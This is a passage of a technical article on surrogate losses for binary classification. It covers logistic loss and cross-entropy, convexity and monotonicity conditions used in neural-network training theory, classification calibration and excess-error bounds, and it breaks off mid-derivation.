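# Convex, Decreasing Surrogate Losses for Classification and the Conditions Neural-Network Training Theory Places on Them

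## Why classifiers are trained on a surrogate loss

Binary classification sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. People judge a classifier by its error rate, the share of new inputs it puts in the wrong class. Training algorithms usually minimise a smoother function, called a surrogate loss, instead of the error rate itself. The usual surrogate for a neural network with two classes is binary cross-entropy.

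A low average surrogate loss does not by itself guarantee a low error rate, so a proof about a trained network's accuracy has to connect the two. Theorists do this by making assumptions about the surrogate's shape, for instance that it is convex or that its slope is bounded.

### Scores, margins and errors

Each input x has a label y, which is +1 or −1. A classifier computes a real number f(x), called the score, and predicts its sign. In a linear classifier, or halfspace, the score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, w·x. In a neural network, it is the output of the last layer. The size of the score doesn't affect the prediction, so scores of 0.01 and 50 both give +1.

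The label times the score is the margin, z = y f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A score of −3 on an example with label −1 gives a margin of 3, and the same score on an example with label +1 gives a margin of −3. (The word has a second use in this field, for the distance between the data points and the boundary of a linear classifier. That distance is the separation margin, γ, and it is a different quantity.)

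The zero-one loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, so as a function of the margin it drops from 1 to 0 at zero. Papers define the loss differently at a margin of exactly zero. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) sets it to 1, while the formula in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) gives one half. Here a margin of zero counts as an error.

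The risk of a classifier is its average loss over the data distribution. Under the zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate. The distribution is unknown in practice, so training uses the empirical risk, the average loss over the training examples.

### Why gradient methods fail on the error count

Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with one or a few examples at a time. Both need a loss that changes when the parameters change slightly.

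A gradient method applied to a classifier's error count would stay where it started, because the gradient of the count is zero wherever it exists. Suppose a classifier gets 87 of 1,000 training examples wrong. A tiny change to one weight shifts all the scores a little, but the count stays at 87 unless some score crosses zero. When a score does cross zero, the count jumps and has no derivative at that point. Frank (2025) notes in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that the derivative of an indicator function, which takes only the values 0 and 1, is zero wherever it exists.

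Finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard in general, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) recount in *Deep learning*, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, a linear program can find one efficiently. Otherwise, replacing the error count with a convex surrogate, one whose graph never bends downwards, makes training a linear classifier tractable.

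Classifiers are typically trained on a surrogate loss because the target loss is too hard to optimise or lacks properties such as differentiability (Zhong, 2025, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*). Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe add a statistical reason, which is that minimising a well-behaved surrogate can limit overfitting, a close fit to the training examples that does not carry over to new ones. Some families of functions can fit every possible labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. For certain families of this kind, theorists can bound the error rate of the function with the lowest average surrogate loss, but no comparable bound is possible for the function with the fewest training errors.

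### Binary cross-entropy is the logistic loss

Binary cross-entropy comes from statistics, where the usual labels are 0 and 1. The derivation in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) starts from a model that outputs a probability p that the label is 1. Writing t for the 0/1 label, the model gives the observed label the probability p if t = 1 and 1 − p if t = 0. The negative logarithm of that probability is

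−[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)].

This is the binary cross-entropy on one example. For either label, only one of its two terms is nonzero. Minimising its average over the data selects the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

A score can be any real number and a probability cannot, so the model passes its score s = f(x) through the sigmoid function:

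p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

A score of zero becomes a probability of one half, and large positive scores come close to 1. Now substitute. If t = 1, the loss is

−log p = log(1 + exp(−s)).

If t = 0, then 1 − p = 1 / (1 + exp(s)), and the loss is

−log(1 − p) = log(1 + exp(s)).

The two results differ only in the sign of s. With labels +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0, so that y = 2t − 1, both cases become log(1 + exp(−y s)). Since y s is the margin, binary cross-entropy is

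ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)),

which is the logistic loss. The two names belong to one function under two ways of writing the labels. Software offers both forms. PyTorch's *SoftMarginLoss*, a routine in a widely used deep-learning library, expects labels of 1 or −1 and computes the second form directly.

Differentiating gives the slope, the negative of the derivative:

−ℓ'(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(z)).

| Margin z | Loss ℓ(z) | Slope −ℓ'(z) |
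|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The magnitude of the slope here equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. That probability is 88 per cent at a margin of −2 and 12 per cent at a margin of 2.

### The slope is the weight of an example in training

Let w stand for all the parameters of a model, and let η be the step size, a small positive number. One step of SGD on the example (x, y) subtracts η times the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule the gradient of ℓ(y f(x)) with respect to w is ℓ'(z) · y · ∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score. The update is therefore

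new w = w + η · (−ℓ'(z)) · y · ∇f(x).

*Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2021) uses this form of the step for a network with one hidden layer, but the form holds for any model whose score has a gradient. The vector y ∇f(x) points in the direction that raises the margin on this example fastest, and it depends only on the model and the data. The surrogate affects the step only through the number −ℓ'(z), which scales it. If the slope is zero, the example does not change the parameters, however large its loss.

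A linear classifier with weights w = (1, 0) gives the input x = (2, 1) a score of 2. If the label is −1, the margin is −2 and the slope is 0.881, so a gradient step with step size 0.1 changes the weights to about (0.824, −0.088) and raises the margin to −1.56. If the label is +1, the margin is 2 and the slope is 0.119, so a step raises the margin only to 2.06. The weights move about 7.4 times as far when the prediction is wrong.

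The same weighting can lead training away from the lowest error count. Suppose a classifier has one weight and the score w·x, and there are four training examples: three with x = 1 and label +1, and one with x = 10 and label −1. Any positive w gets three of the four right, and any negative w gets only one right. If logistic training starts at w = 0, every margin is zero and every example has slope 0.5. The three examples at x = 1 contribute 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the gradient step, and the fourth contributes 0.5 × (−10) = −5, which outweighs them, so w moves below zero. It settles near −0.16, where the average loss is about 0.63 and three of the four examples are misclassified. A more flexible classifier, whose scores at x = 1 and x = 10 could be set separately, would get all four right.

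### Other surrogates

Many other functions of the margin can replace the zero-one loss. Each weights the examples differently, and the last two columns of the table show the weights for a wrong prediction with margin −2 and a correct one with margin 2.

| Loss | ℓ(z) | Slope −ℓ'(z) | Slope at −2 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 1 / (1 + exp(z)) | 0.881 | 0.119 |
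| Hinge | max(1 − z, 0) | 1 if z < 1, 0 if z > 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Perceptron | max(−z, 0) | 1 if z < 0, 0 if z > 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | max(1 − z, 0)² | 2 max(1 − z, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | exp(−z) | 7.389 | 0.135 |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 2(1 − z) | 6 | −2 |
| Linear | 1 − z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(z) | 1 − tanh²(z) | 0.071 | 0.071 |

A negative slope, as in the row for the squared loss, means that the gradient step lowers the margin. The hinge loss has a corner at z = 1, and the perceptron loss has one at z = 0. No derivative exists at these corners, so training code uses the slope from one side.

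The hinge loss comes from the support vector machine, which finds a boundary with a wide gap on either side, and the exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, which adds many weak classifiers together to form a strong one. The perceptron loss is older than both methods, and the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) trace it to Frank Rosenblatt's work of 1958. Charoenphakdee and colleagues list the linear loss as "unhinged", since it is the hinge loss without the flat part.

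Papers scale the same loss differently. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama write the sigmoid loss as 1 / (1 + exp(z)), and 1 − tanh(z) equals 2 / (1 + exp(2z)), which is the same curve at twice the height and half the width. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe multiply the logistic loss by a constant when they plot it beside the others. With natural logarithms, the logistic loss is 0.693 at a margin of zero, below the zero-one loss of 1, and dividing it by log 2 makes it at least as large as the zero-one loss at every margin. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change which classifier has the lowest average loss, but it multiplies every slope, which has the same effect on a gradient step as multiplying the step size by the same constant.

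### The five conditions

Theorems about trained networks usually state what they need from the surrogate as a short list of assumptions. The list that Frei, Cao and Gu use, for a theorem on one-hidden-layer networks trained by SGD on partly wrong labels, has five entries:

1. The loss is convex and twice differentiable. Its graph never bends downwards, so the slope −ℓ' never grows as the margin grows, and the slope itself has a derivative everywhere.
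2. The loss is decreasing. A larger margin never means a larger loss, though flat stretches are allowable.
3. The loss is 1-Lipschitz. The slope never exceeds 1 in size, so a change of one unit in the margin changes the loss by at most one unit.
4. The slope at zero, −ℓ'(0), is positive. An example that sits exactly on the decision boundary still has some weight in training.
5. For every margin z ≥ 1, the slope −ℓ'(z) is at most 1/z. An example that the classifier gets right with a margin of 10 can have a weight of at most 0.1.

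Binary cross-entropy meets all five conditions. Its slope, 1 / (1 + exp(z)), falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the margin z grows and never reaches either value, which satisfies the first three. The fourth holds because the slope at zero is 0.5. The fifth holds because exp(z) is larger than z, so the slope is smaller than 1/z at every positive margin. At z = 2 the slope is 0.119 against a limit of 0.5, and at z = 10 it is about 0.000045 against a limit of 0.1.

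## Convexity and monotone decrease

A surrogate loss ℓ is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. For all margins u and v and every λ between 0 and 1,

ℓ(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λℓ(u) + (1 − λ)ℓ(v).

The loss is decreasing if ℓ(v) ≤ ℓ(u) whenever v > u. Most surrogates have this property because researchers choose them so that large margins correspond to small losses, as *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* explains.

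For a differentiable loss, convexity is equivalent to the tangent inequality,

ℓ(v) ≥ ℓ(u) + ℓ'(u)(v − u),

which means that every tangent line lies on or below the whole graph. The *Comment* calls this the key property of a convex function. A slightly more general version covers functions with corners, such as the hinge loss.

### The slope is nonnegative and ordered

Writing the tangent inequality a second time with u and v exchanged, and adding the two, gives

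0 ≥ (ℓ'(u) − ℓ'(v))(v − u).

Convexity alone implies that ℓ'(u) ≤ ℓ'(v) whenever u < v, so −ℓ' is no larger at the margin v than at the smaller margin u. Because ℓ is also decreasing, −ℓ' is never negative.

The slope acts as an example's weight in training. Because the slope is nonnegative, a small step on an example never lowers its margin. Because the slope never increases as the margin grows, an example with a margin of −3 has at least as much weight as one with a margin of 0. For the logistic loss, the weights at margins of −3, 0 and 3 are 0.953, 0.5 and 0.047.

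The ordering applies only to the weight. The length of the step also depends on the gradient of the score, which is why one example at x = 10 earlier outweighed three at x = 1. A step on one example can lower the margins of others.

Frei and colleagues also use the negated derivative of a convex, decreasing loss as a loss, since it is nonnegative and decreasing. For the logistic loss, the negated derivative is 1 / (1 + exp(z)), the sigmoid loss.

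### Convexity in the score and in the weights

Gradient descent changes a model's weights, so its behavior depends on the shape of the average loss as a function of the weights. For a linear classifier, the margin y(w·x) is linear in w, so a loss that is convex in the margin is also convex in w. Averaging over examples preserves convexity. Bartlett and colleagues give this as the reason a convex surrogate leads to a tractable problem.

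Let L(w) be the average loss of a linear classifier with weights w. Where the gradient of L is zero, the tangent inequality reduces to L(v) ≥ L(w) for every v, so gradient descent can stop only at a global minimum. A global minimum may not exist. If a linear classifier separates the two classes, its average logistic loss approaches zero as its weights are scaled up but never reaches zero.

This guarantee fails even for a very small network. Consider a model with weights a and b and score a·b·x. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) describes it as a two-layer linear model with a single neuron. With one training example, x = 1 and label +1, the margin is ab. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give a margin of 4 and a logistic loss of 0.018, but the loss at their midpoint, (0, 0), is 0.693. The loss is therefore not convex in the weights, because a convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint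 than at both ends.

The gradient at (0, 0) is zero as well, because the derivatives with respect to a and b are ℓ'(ab)·b and ℓ'(ab)·a. Gradient descent started there never moves. The point is a saddle, because the loss falls to 0.688 at (0.1, 0.1) and rises to 0.698 at (0.1, −0.1).

Changing the loss would not, in general, make the objective convex in the weights. For regression, *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021) proves that if the objective is convex in the weights for every possible set of target values, the model must be linear in its weights.

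In some networks, the training objective is non-convex in the weights but still has no local minima that are not global. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, studied networks that multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, of which a·b·x is the smallest example. They proved that every local minimum is global, though saddle points can remain, if the loss is convex and differentiable in the output and the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input layer, or all at least as wide as the output layer. The proof needs differentiability, and they constructed a convex, Lipschitz loss with corners for which a two-layer linear network has a local minimum that is not global.

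Practical networks also have nonlinear units, most commonly the ReLU, which outputs max(u, 0). These can create bad local minima. Suppose that 60 of 100 training examples have label +1, and that every hidden unit receives a negative input, and so outputs zero, on all 100. The network then gives every example the same score. The average logistic loss is lowest when that score is log(60/40), or 0.405, which misclassifies all 40 negative examples. Small changes to the hidden weights leave every unit at zero, so no small change lowers the loss. *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) proved that ReLU networks trained on a smooth version of the hinge loss have such a local minimum for any data set, with an error rate at least as high as the share of the rarer class.

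### What convexity in the score still gives a network

The loss remains a convex function of the margin whatever model produces the score, so the slope remains nonnegative and ordered. In the product model, write g for the slope at the current margin. One gradient step replaces a with a + ηgb and b with b + ηga, and multiplying these out gives

new margin = ab + ηg(a² + b²) + η²g²ab.

Since |ab| is at most (a² + b²)/2, the step increases the margin whenever g is positive, ηg is below 2 and the weights are not both zero. For the logistic loss, g is always below 1, so any positive step size η up to 2 keeps ηg below 2.

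The increase in margin depends on the weights. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give a margin of 1 and a logistic slope of 0.269, but a step size of 0.1 moves the first pair to a margin of 1.05 and the second to 3.69. The factor a² + b² also sets the curvature of the loss at a minimum, and standard theory requires a step size below 2 divided by the curvature.

Gan proved that gradient descent on this model can converge even when it starts slightly above that limit. The margin first oscillates around its best value while a² + b² slowly shrinks, and training settles just inside the limit. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) earlier studied the same model with convex losses that are symmetric around zero. Both analyses cover losses that have a minimum at a finite score and so are not decreasing, and Gan's theorem also does not require convexity. Binary cross-entropy has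 such a minimum when the target probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, as it does under label smoothing.

The tangent inequality also carries over to any network whose score has a gradient, in a weaker form. Let w be the current weights, z the margin they give on an example, and v some other weights. Replace the network by its linear approximation around w, and let z̃ be the margin that v would have under this approximation, so that z̃ = z + y∇f(w)·(v − w). The gradient of the loss on the example is ℓ'(z) y∇f(w), so its inner product with w − v is ℓ'(z)(z − z̃). By the tangent inequality,

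(gradient at w)·(w − v) ≥ ℓ(z) − ℓ(z̃).

If the right-hand side is positive, a small enough gradient step brings the weights closer to v. In the product model with logistic loss, take v = (2, 2), whose true margin is 4. From w = (0.5, 0.5), the approximate margin z̃ is 1.75. Its loss, 0.160, is below the current loss of 0.576, so a small enough step moves the weights towards v. From w = (−0.5, −0.5), z̃ is −2.25, so the inequality does not guarantee progress towards v, and descent makes both weights more negative. At (0, 0), z̃ is 0 for every v, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0.

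Frei and Gu (2022), in *Proxy Convexity*, build a general method on inequalities of this kind. They require an objective F to satisfy ∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ G(w) − H(v) for all w and v, where G and H are two other functions of the weights. A convex F satisfies this with G = H = F. If the gradient's length never exceeds a constant K and the step size η is at most ε/K², then within ‖w₀ − v‖² / (ηε) steps from a starting point w₀, gradient descent finds weights at which G is at most H(v) + ε. The hard part is then finding a useful G and H for a given network. Frei and Gu fit existing proofs for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that stay close to their initial weights into this form.

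*Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020) considers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a penalty on the squared size of the weights. It shows that if the loss is convex in the score and there are enough hidden units, the training objective has the same minimum value as a convex problem whose solution can be converted into weights for the network.

### Losses with only one of the two properties

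The squared loss is convex but not decreasing, and the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(z), is decreasing but not convex.

| Loss | Convex | Decreasing | Slope at −3 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes | yes | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| Squared | yes | no | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Sigmoid | no | yes | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0099 |

The squared loss, (1 − z)², is convex, so its negative derivative, 2(1 − z), decreases as the margin z grows, but it turns negative above a margin of 1. A gradient step on a correctly classified example with a margin of 3 therefore lowers that margin. The derivative there has magnitude 4, while the logistic loss's derivative always has magnitude below 1.

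Liang and colleagues give an example where minimizing squared loss, which penalizes margins above 1, reduces accuracy. Half the data are positive and sit at x = 1.25; the other half are negative and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model is a line, ax + b. The line 8x − 9 classifies every point correctly with a margin of at least 1, so its hinge loss is zero. Its average squared loss is about 10.7, because negative points near x = 0 have margins close to 9. The line with the lowest squared loss, about 2.06x − 1.8, has an average loss of 0.23 but crosses zero at x = 0.875, so it misclassifies the negative points between 0.875 and 1, which are one sixteenth of the data.

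A model that could set the score at each input separately would avoid these errors. If the label at an input is +1 with probability p, the score 2p − 1 minimizes the expected squared loss, and it has the sign of the more likely label. Another remedy is to set the loss to zero for margins above 1, which gives the squared hinge loss and restores the decreasing property.

The sigmoid loss decreases everywhere, but it is steepest at a margin of zero and nearly flat far from zero on either side. An example with a margin of −3 therefore contributes about a hundredth as much to the gradient as an example on the boundary. For a linear classifier with a single weight, one example at x = 1, and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes about 520 steps to raise the margin from −3 to 0 with the sigmoid loss and 40 with the logistic loss. Starting from −6, it takes about 203,000 steps with the sigmoid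 loss and 70 with the logistic loss.

Even a linear classifier can have a bad local minimum under the sigmoid loss. In the earlier example, three points at x = 1 have label +1 and one at x = 10 has label −1. A large positive weight w misclassifies only the fourth point, and the average loss approaches its lowest value, 0.5, as w grows. Gradient descent from w = 0 moves toward negative w because the fourth point dominates the first step. With small steps it stops at a local minimum near w = −0.12, where the average loss is 0.88 and three of the four predictions are wrong. Gradient descent on the logistic loss also reaches a negative weight, but that weight is the global minimum.

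Experiments with networks show a related weakness in the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability that a model gives to the right label. With two classes, it is the sigmoid loss. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) describes it as weighting all examples equally and reports severe underfitting, meaning that the model fails to fit even its training data well. The weights are equal when the loss is differentiated with respect to the probability. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) disputes the description because, once the gradient includes the step from score to probability, the loss gives more weight to examples with moderate margins. It also finds that the loss underfits when all the labels are correct, so wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation.

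### The weight of wrong labels

There is a standing objection to convexity. If a convex, decreasing loss is not constant, its slope is positive at some margin m. The tangent at m then forces

ℓ(z) ≥ ℓ(m) + (−ℓ'(m))(m − z)

for every z below m. The loss therefore grows at least linearly as the margin falls, and the ordering keeps the slope at or above its value at m. For the logistic loss with m = 0, the loss at a negative margin is at least 0.693 + 0.5|z| and the slope is at least 0.5.

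A mislabelled training example has a negative margin exactly when the classifier predicts its true class. Under the logistic loss, the more confident that correct prediction is, the more weight the example gets against it. If all score gradients have the same norm, one mislabelled example at a margin of −3 weighs as much as about 20 correctly labelled examples at a margin of 3 under the logistic loss, and as much as one under the sigmoid loss.

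*Ranking via Robust Binary Classification and Parallel Parameter Estimation in Large-Scale Data* (2014) describes how fitting a linear classifier with a convex loss reduces the loss on outliers at the expense of ordinary points. A loss that levels off at very negative margins largely ignores outliers, but a convex, decreasing loss cannot level off there unless it is constant. *Support Vector Machine Classifier via L0/1 Soft-Margin Loss* (2019) likewise attributes the weak robustness of convex losses to their unboundedness. According to *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025), surrogates such as the hinge loss perform well when there is little noise but worse than the zero-one loss when there are outliers, while non-convex replacements can be prohibitively slow to optimise.

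## The slope at zero, and when a small surrogate risk means few errors

If the loss has a nonzero slope at zero, −ℓ'(0) > 0, the average slope over the data gives an upper bound on the error rate. For a convex loss, this condition also determines whether a classifier with nearly the lowest possible average loss must have nearly the lowest possible error rate.

### Bounding the error rate by the average slope

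The slope risk of a classifier is the average of −ℓ'(z) over the data distribution. For a convex, decreasing loss, the slope is never negative and never grows with the margin. An error has z ≤ 0, so the slope on every error is at least −ℓ'(0). If the error rate is E, the errors alone contribute at least E · |ℓ'(0)| to the slope risk, and the correct predictions cannot subtract from it. Therefore

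error rate ≤ slope risk / |ℓ'(0)|.

This is a case of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can reach a given level by its average divided by that level. Frei and colleagues use the bound in this form in their theorem on trained networks. (The middle line of their printed derivation compares the slope with 0, where the argument needs −ℓ'(0).)

The bound fails if the slope at zero is zero, as it is for the convex, decreasing loss max(−z, 0)². With this loss, a classifier that gives every input a score of zero has a slope risk of zero, although every prediction counts as an error.

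Here is the calculation for the logistic loss on five examples, one of which is an error.

| Margin | Slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.474 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 1.313 |
| Average | 0.309 | 0.455 |
| Average divided by the value at margin 0 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The true error rate is 0.2. The last column also gives a bound, because the loss is decreasing and so is at least ℓ(0) = 0.693 on every error. Both bounds are loose, mostly because correct predictions with small margins still have sizeable slopes and losses. The four correct predictions make up more than half of the slope bound.

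If the margin of −1 becomes −50, the error rate is still 0.2. The average slope rises to 0.363 and the slope bound to 0.73. The average loss rises to 10.2, which gives a bound of 14.7, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. The logistic slope is always below 1, so one example out of n adds less than 2/n to the slope bound. The loss is unbounded, so a single confident mistake or wrong label can make the loss bound useless.

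The slope bound is weak when labels are noisy. Suppose the label is +1 with probability 0.6 at every input, so that no classifier has an error rate below 0.4. The logistic slopes at the scores s and −s add up to 1, so their average with weights 0.6 and 0.4 is at least 0.4 at every input. The bound is then at least 0.8 even for the best classifier. Recognising a good classifier on such data therefore requires comparing it with the best one.

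### Classification calibration

The excess risk of a classifier is its average surrogate loss minus the lowest average that any function could reach. Its excess error is its error rate minus the lowest error rate that any function could reach. The question is whether a small excess risk guarantees a small excess error.

Let q be the probability that the label at a given input is +1. If the classifier gives this input the score s, the expected loss there is

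C(s) = qℓ(s) + (1 − q)ℓ(−s).

If a classifier can be any function, it can set the score at each input separately, so it minimises the average loss by minimising C at every input. C\*(q) is the lowest value that C can approach as s varies. The correct sign of s is positive if q is above one half and negative if q is below it.

Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every q other than one half, scores that are zero or have the wrong sign cannot bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to C\*(q). The definition uses the infimum C\*(q) instead of a best score because a best score may not exist. At q = 1, for example, the logistic loss keeps falling as the score grows.

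They prove that a loss is calibrated if and only if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose excess risk shrinks to zero also has an excess error that shrinks to zero.

A convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and ℓ'(0) < 0. The proof uses only the tangent inequality. The two labels play symmetric roles, so we only need to consider q > 1/2.

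Suppose ℓ'(0) exists and is negative. The derivative of C at zero is qℓ'(0) − (1 − q)ℓ'(0) = (2q − 1)ℓ'(0), which is negative, so a small positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. C is convex, since it is a weighted average of two convex functions, and therefore lies on or above its tangent at zero:

C(s) ≥ ℓ(0) + (2q − 1)ℓ'(0)s.

For s ≤ 0 the added term is zero or positive, so no such score gives a conditional risk below ℓ(0). Some positive score does, so the loss is calibrated.

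For the converse, let a be the slope just to the left of zero and b the slope just to the right. Both exist for any convex loss, and a ≥ b. For s > 0, the straight lines with these slopes give ℓ(s) ≥ ℓ(0) − bs and ℓ(−s) ≥ ℓ(0) + as, so

C(s) ≥ ℓ(0) + ((1 − q)a − qb)s.

If the loss has a corner at zero, then a > b. The bracket equals (a − b)/2 > 0 at q = 1/2 and stays positive for q slightly above one half. If there is no corner but the slope at zero is not positive, then a = b ≤ 0 and the bracket is (1 − 2q)a, which is nonnegative for q above one half. In both cases, no positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero for these values of q, even though +1 is the more likely label, so the loss is not calibrated.

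### A loss with a corner at zero

Bartlett and colleagues give an example that is strictly convex and strictly decreasing but fails the test: ℓ(z) = exp(−2z) for z ≤ 0 and exp(−z) for z > 0. The slope is −2 just to the left of zero and −1 just to the right.

For an input with q = 0.4, a classifier should predict −1, but the expected loss is smallest at a score of zero. It is exactly 1 there, compared with 1.031 at −0.1 and 1.095 at 0.1. As the score drops below zero, the likelier label's contribution to the expected loss initially falls by 0.6 per unit, while the other label's rises by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per unit. The logistic loss has no corner, and its expected value is smallest at log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405.

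A classifier can then make the wrong prediction and still have an expected loss arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For example, a score of 0.001 has an expected loss of 1.0008 but predicts +1, which is wrong 60 per cent of the time, while −1 would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. As the score approaches zero from above, the excess risk vanishes but the excess error stays at 0.2.

For a decreasing loss with a corner at zero, the bracket in the proof is nonnegative for q up to a/(a + b). If the slope has size 2 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, the best score is zero whenever q lies between 1/3 and 2/3. For the perceptron loss, max(−z, 0), the sizes are 1 and 0, so zero is a best score at every input, even when the label is certain. The hinge loss has its corner at z = 1, so the corner doesn't prevent calibration.

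Frank's test also covers non-convex losses. A continuous, decreasing loss that tends to zero at large margins has the consistency property exactly when C\*(q) < ℓ(0) for every q other than one half. The kinked loss fails because C\*(0.4) and ℓ(0) are both 1. The sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(z), passes because C\*(q) = 2 min(q, 1 − q), which is less than ℓ(0) = 1 unless q is one half.

### From excess risk to excess error

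Calibration guarantees that the excess error vanishes as the excess surrogate risk goes to zero. A trained classifier always has some excess surrogate risk left, so a useful theorem has to bound the excess error at that level of risk. Bartlett and colleagues do this with a function they call the ψ-transform.

Predicting the less likely label at an input raises the chance of an error there by |2q − 1|. Call this increase θ. The excess error of a classifier is the average of θ over the inputs where it predicts the less likely label, with zero for all others. (For this count a score of exactly zero has to stand for one fixed label, say −1, instead of being an error under both.)

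The ψ-transform measures how much expected loss the wrong sign costs at an input with a given θ. In general, it is the lowest expected loss with the wrong sign minus the lowest expected loss overall, replaced by its largest convex lower bound where it is not convex. For a convex, calibrated loss, the proof above shows that the lowest expected loss with the wrong sign is ℓ(0), so

ψ(θ) = ℓ(0) − C\*((1 + θ)/2).

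This is already convex, because C\* is a minimum of functions that are linear in q and is therefore concave. The bound is then

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess risk.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. So ψ(excess error) is at most the average over all inputs of a quantity that equals ψ(θ) where the prediction is wrong and zero elsewhere. At each input where the prediction is wrong, the classifier's expected loss is at least ℓ(0), so it exceeds the lowest possible value by at least ψ(θ). Averaging over inputs shows that ψ(excess error) is at most the excess risk.

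Each loss needs one minimisation, and it is enough to take q above one half, so that θ = 2q − 1.

For the logistic loss, setting the derivative of C to zero gives s = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. Substituting this gives C\*(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), the entropy of the label. With q = (1 + θ)/2,

ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)].

This is never below θ²/2.

The expected hinge loss is 1 − θs for scores s between −1 and 1, and higher outside that range if q is below 1. The minimum is at s = 1, so C\* = 1 − θ and ψ(θ) = θ.

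For the exponential loss, the best score is half the log-odds, which gives C\*(q) = 2√(q(1 − q)) = √(1 − θ²), so ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

The expected squared loss is 1 − 2θs + s², which is lowest at s = θ, so ψ(θ) = θ². The squared hinge loss gives the same ψ, because the best score lies between −1 and 1, where the two losses are equal.

The last column of the next table gives the solution θ of ψ(θ) = 0.02, which is the largest excess error that a classifier with an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 can have.

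| Loss | Best score for q > ½ | ψ(θ) | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(q/(1 − q)) | about θ²/2 for small θ | 0.20 |
| Hinge | 1 | θ | 0.02 |
| Exponential | ½ log(q/(1 − q)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |
| Squared | 2q − 1 | θ² | 0.14 |

These bounds cannot be improved without knowing more about the data. For any θ, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution and a classifier with an excess error of θ and an excess risk as close to ψ(θ) as desired. For example, with the logistic loss, if q is 0.6 at every input and the classifier scores every input just below zero, the excess error is 0.2 and the excess risk is 0.693 − 0.673, or 0.020.

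### Why the hinge loss is not simply the best choice

The bounds of 0.02 and 0.20 are not enough to favor the hinge loss, because both assume an excess risk of 0.02, which does not mean the same thing for every loss. Dividing the logistic loss by log 2, for example, doesn't change how it ranks classifiers, but it changes the bound at 0.02 to 0.17. More importantly, the table leaves out how much data and computation it takes to reach a given excess risk.

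Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, studied this trade-off with a smoothed hinge loss,

ℓ(z) = (1/γ) log(1 + exp(γ(1 − z))),

where the letter γ stands for a smoothing parameter and not for a separation margin. As γ grows, the curve approaches the hinge loss. An excess risk of 0.02 gives a bound on the excess error of about 0.12 at γ = 1 and 0.032 at γ = 10, against 0.02 for the hinge loss itself. The largest curvature of the loss is γ/4, so it is ten times as high at γ = 10. High curvature calls for smaller steps in training, and smooth losses also have better guarantees on how the average loss carries over from training data to new data. Mahdavi and colleagues add up the errors from optimisation, from the finite sample and from the transfer between losses. With a suitable γ and under favourable conditions, their bound on the excess error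 falls faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

The best scores also differ. Where q passes through one half, the best hinge score jumps from −1 to 1, while the best logistic score passes smoothly through zero. A model that produces smooth functions may approximate the best score more closely under the logistic loss.

### Smooth losses with a linear bound

The square root in the logistic bound comes from the curvature of the loss at zero. For a small θ and a score s near zero, the expected loss is approximately

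ℓ(0) + θℓ'(0)s + ½ℓ''(0)s².

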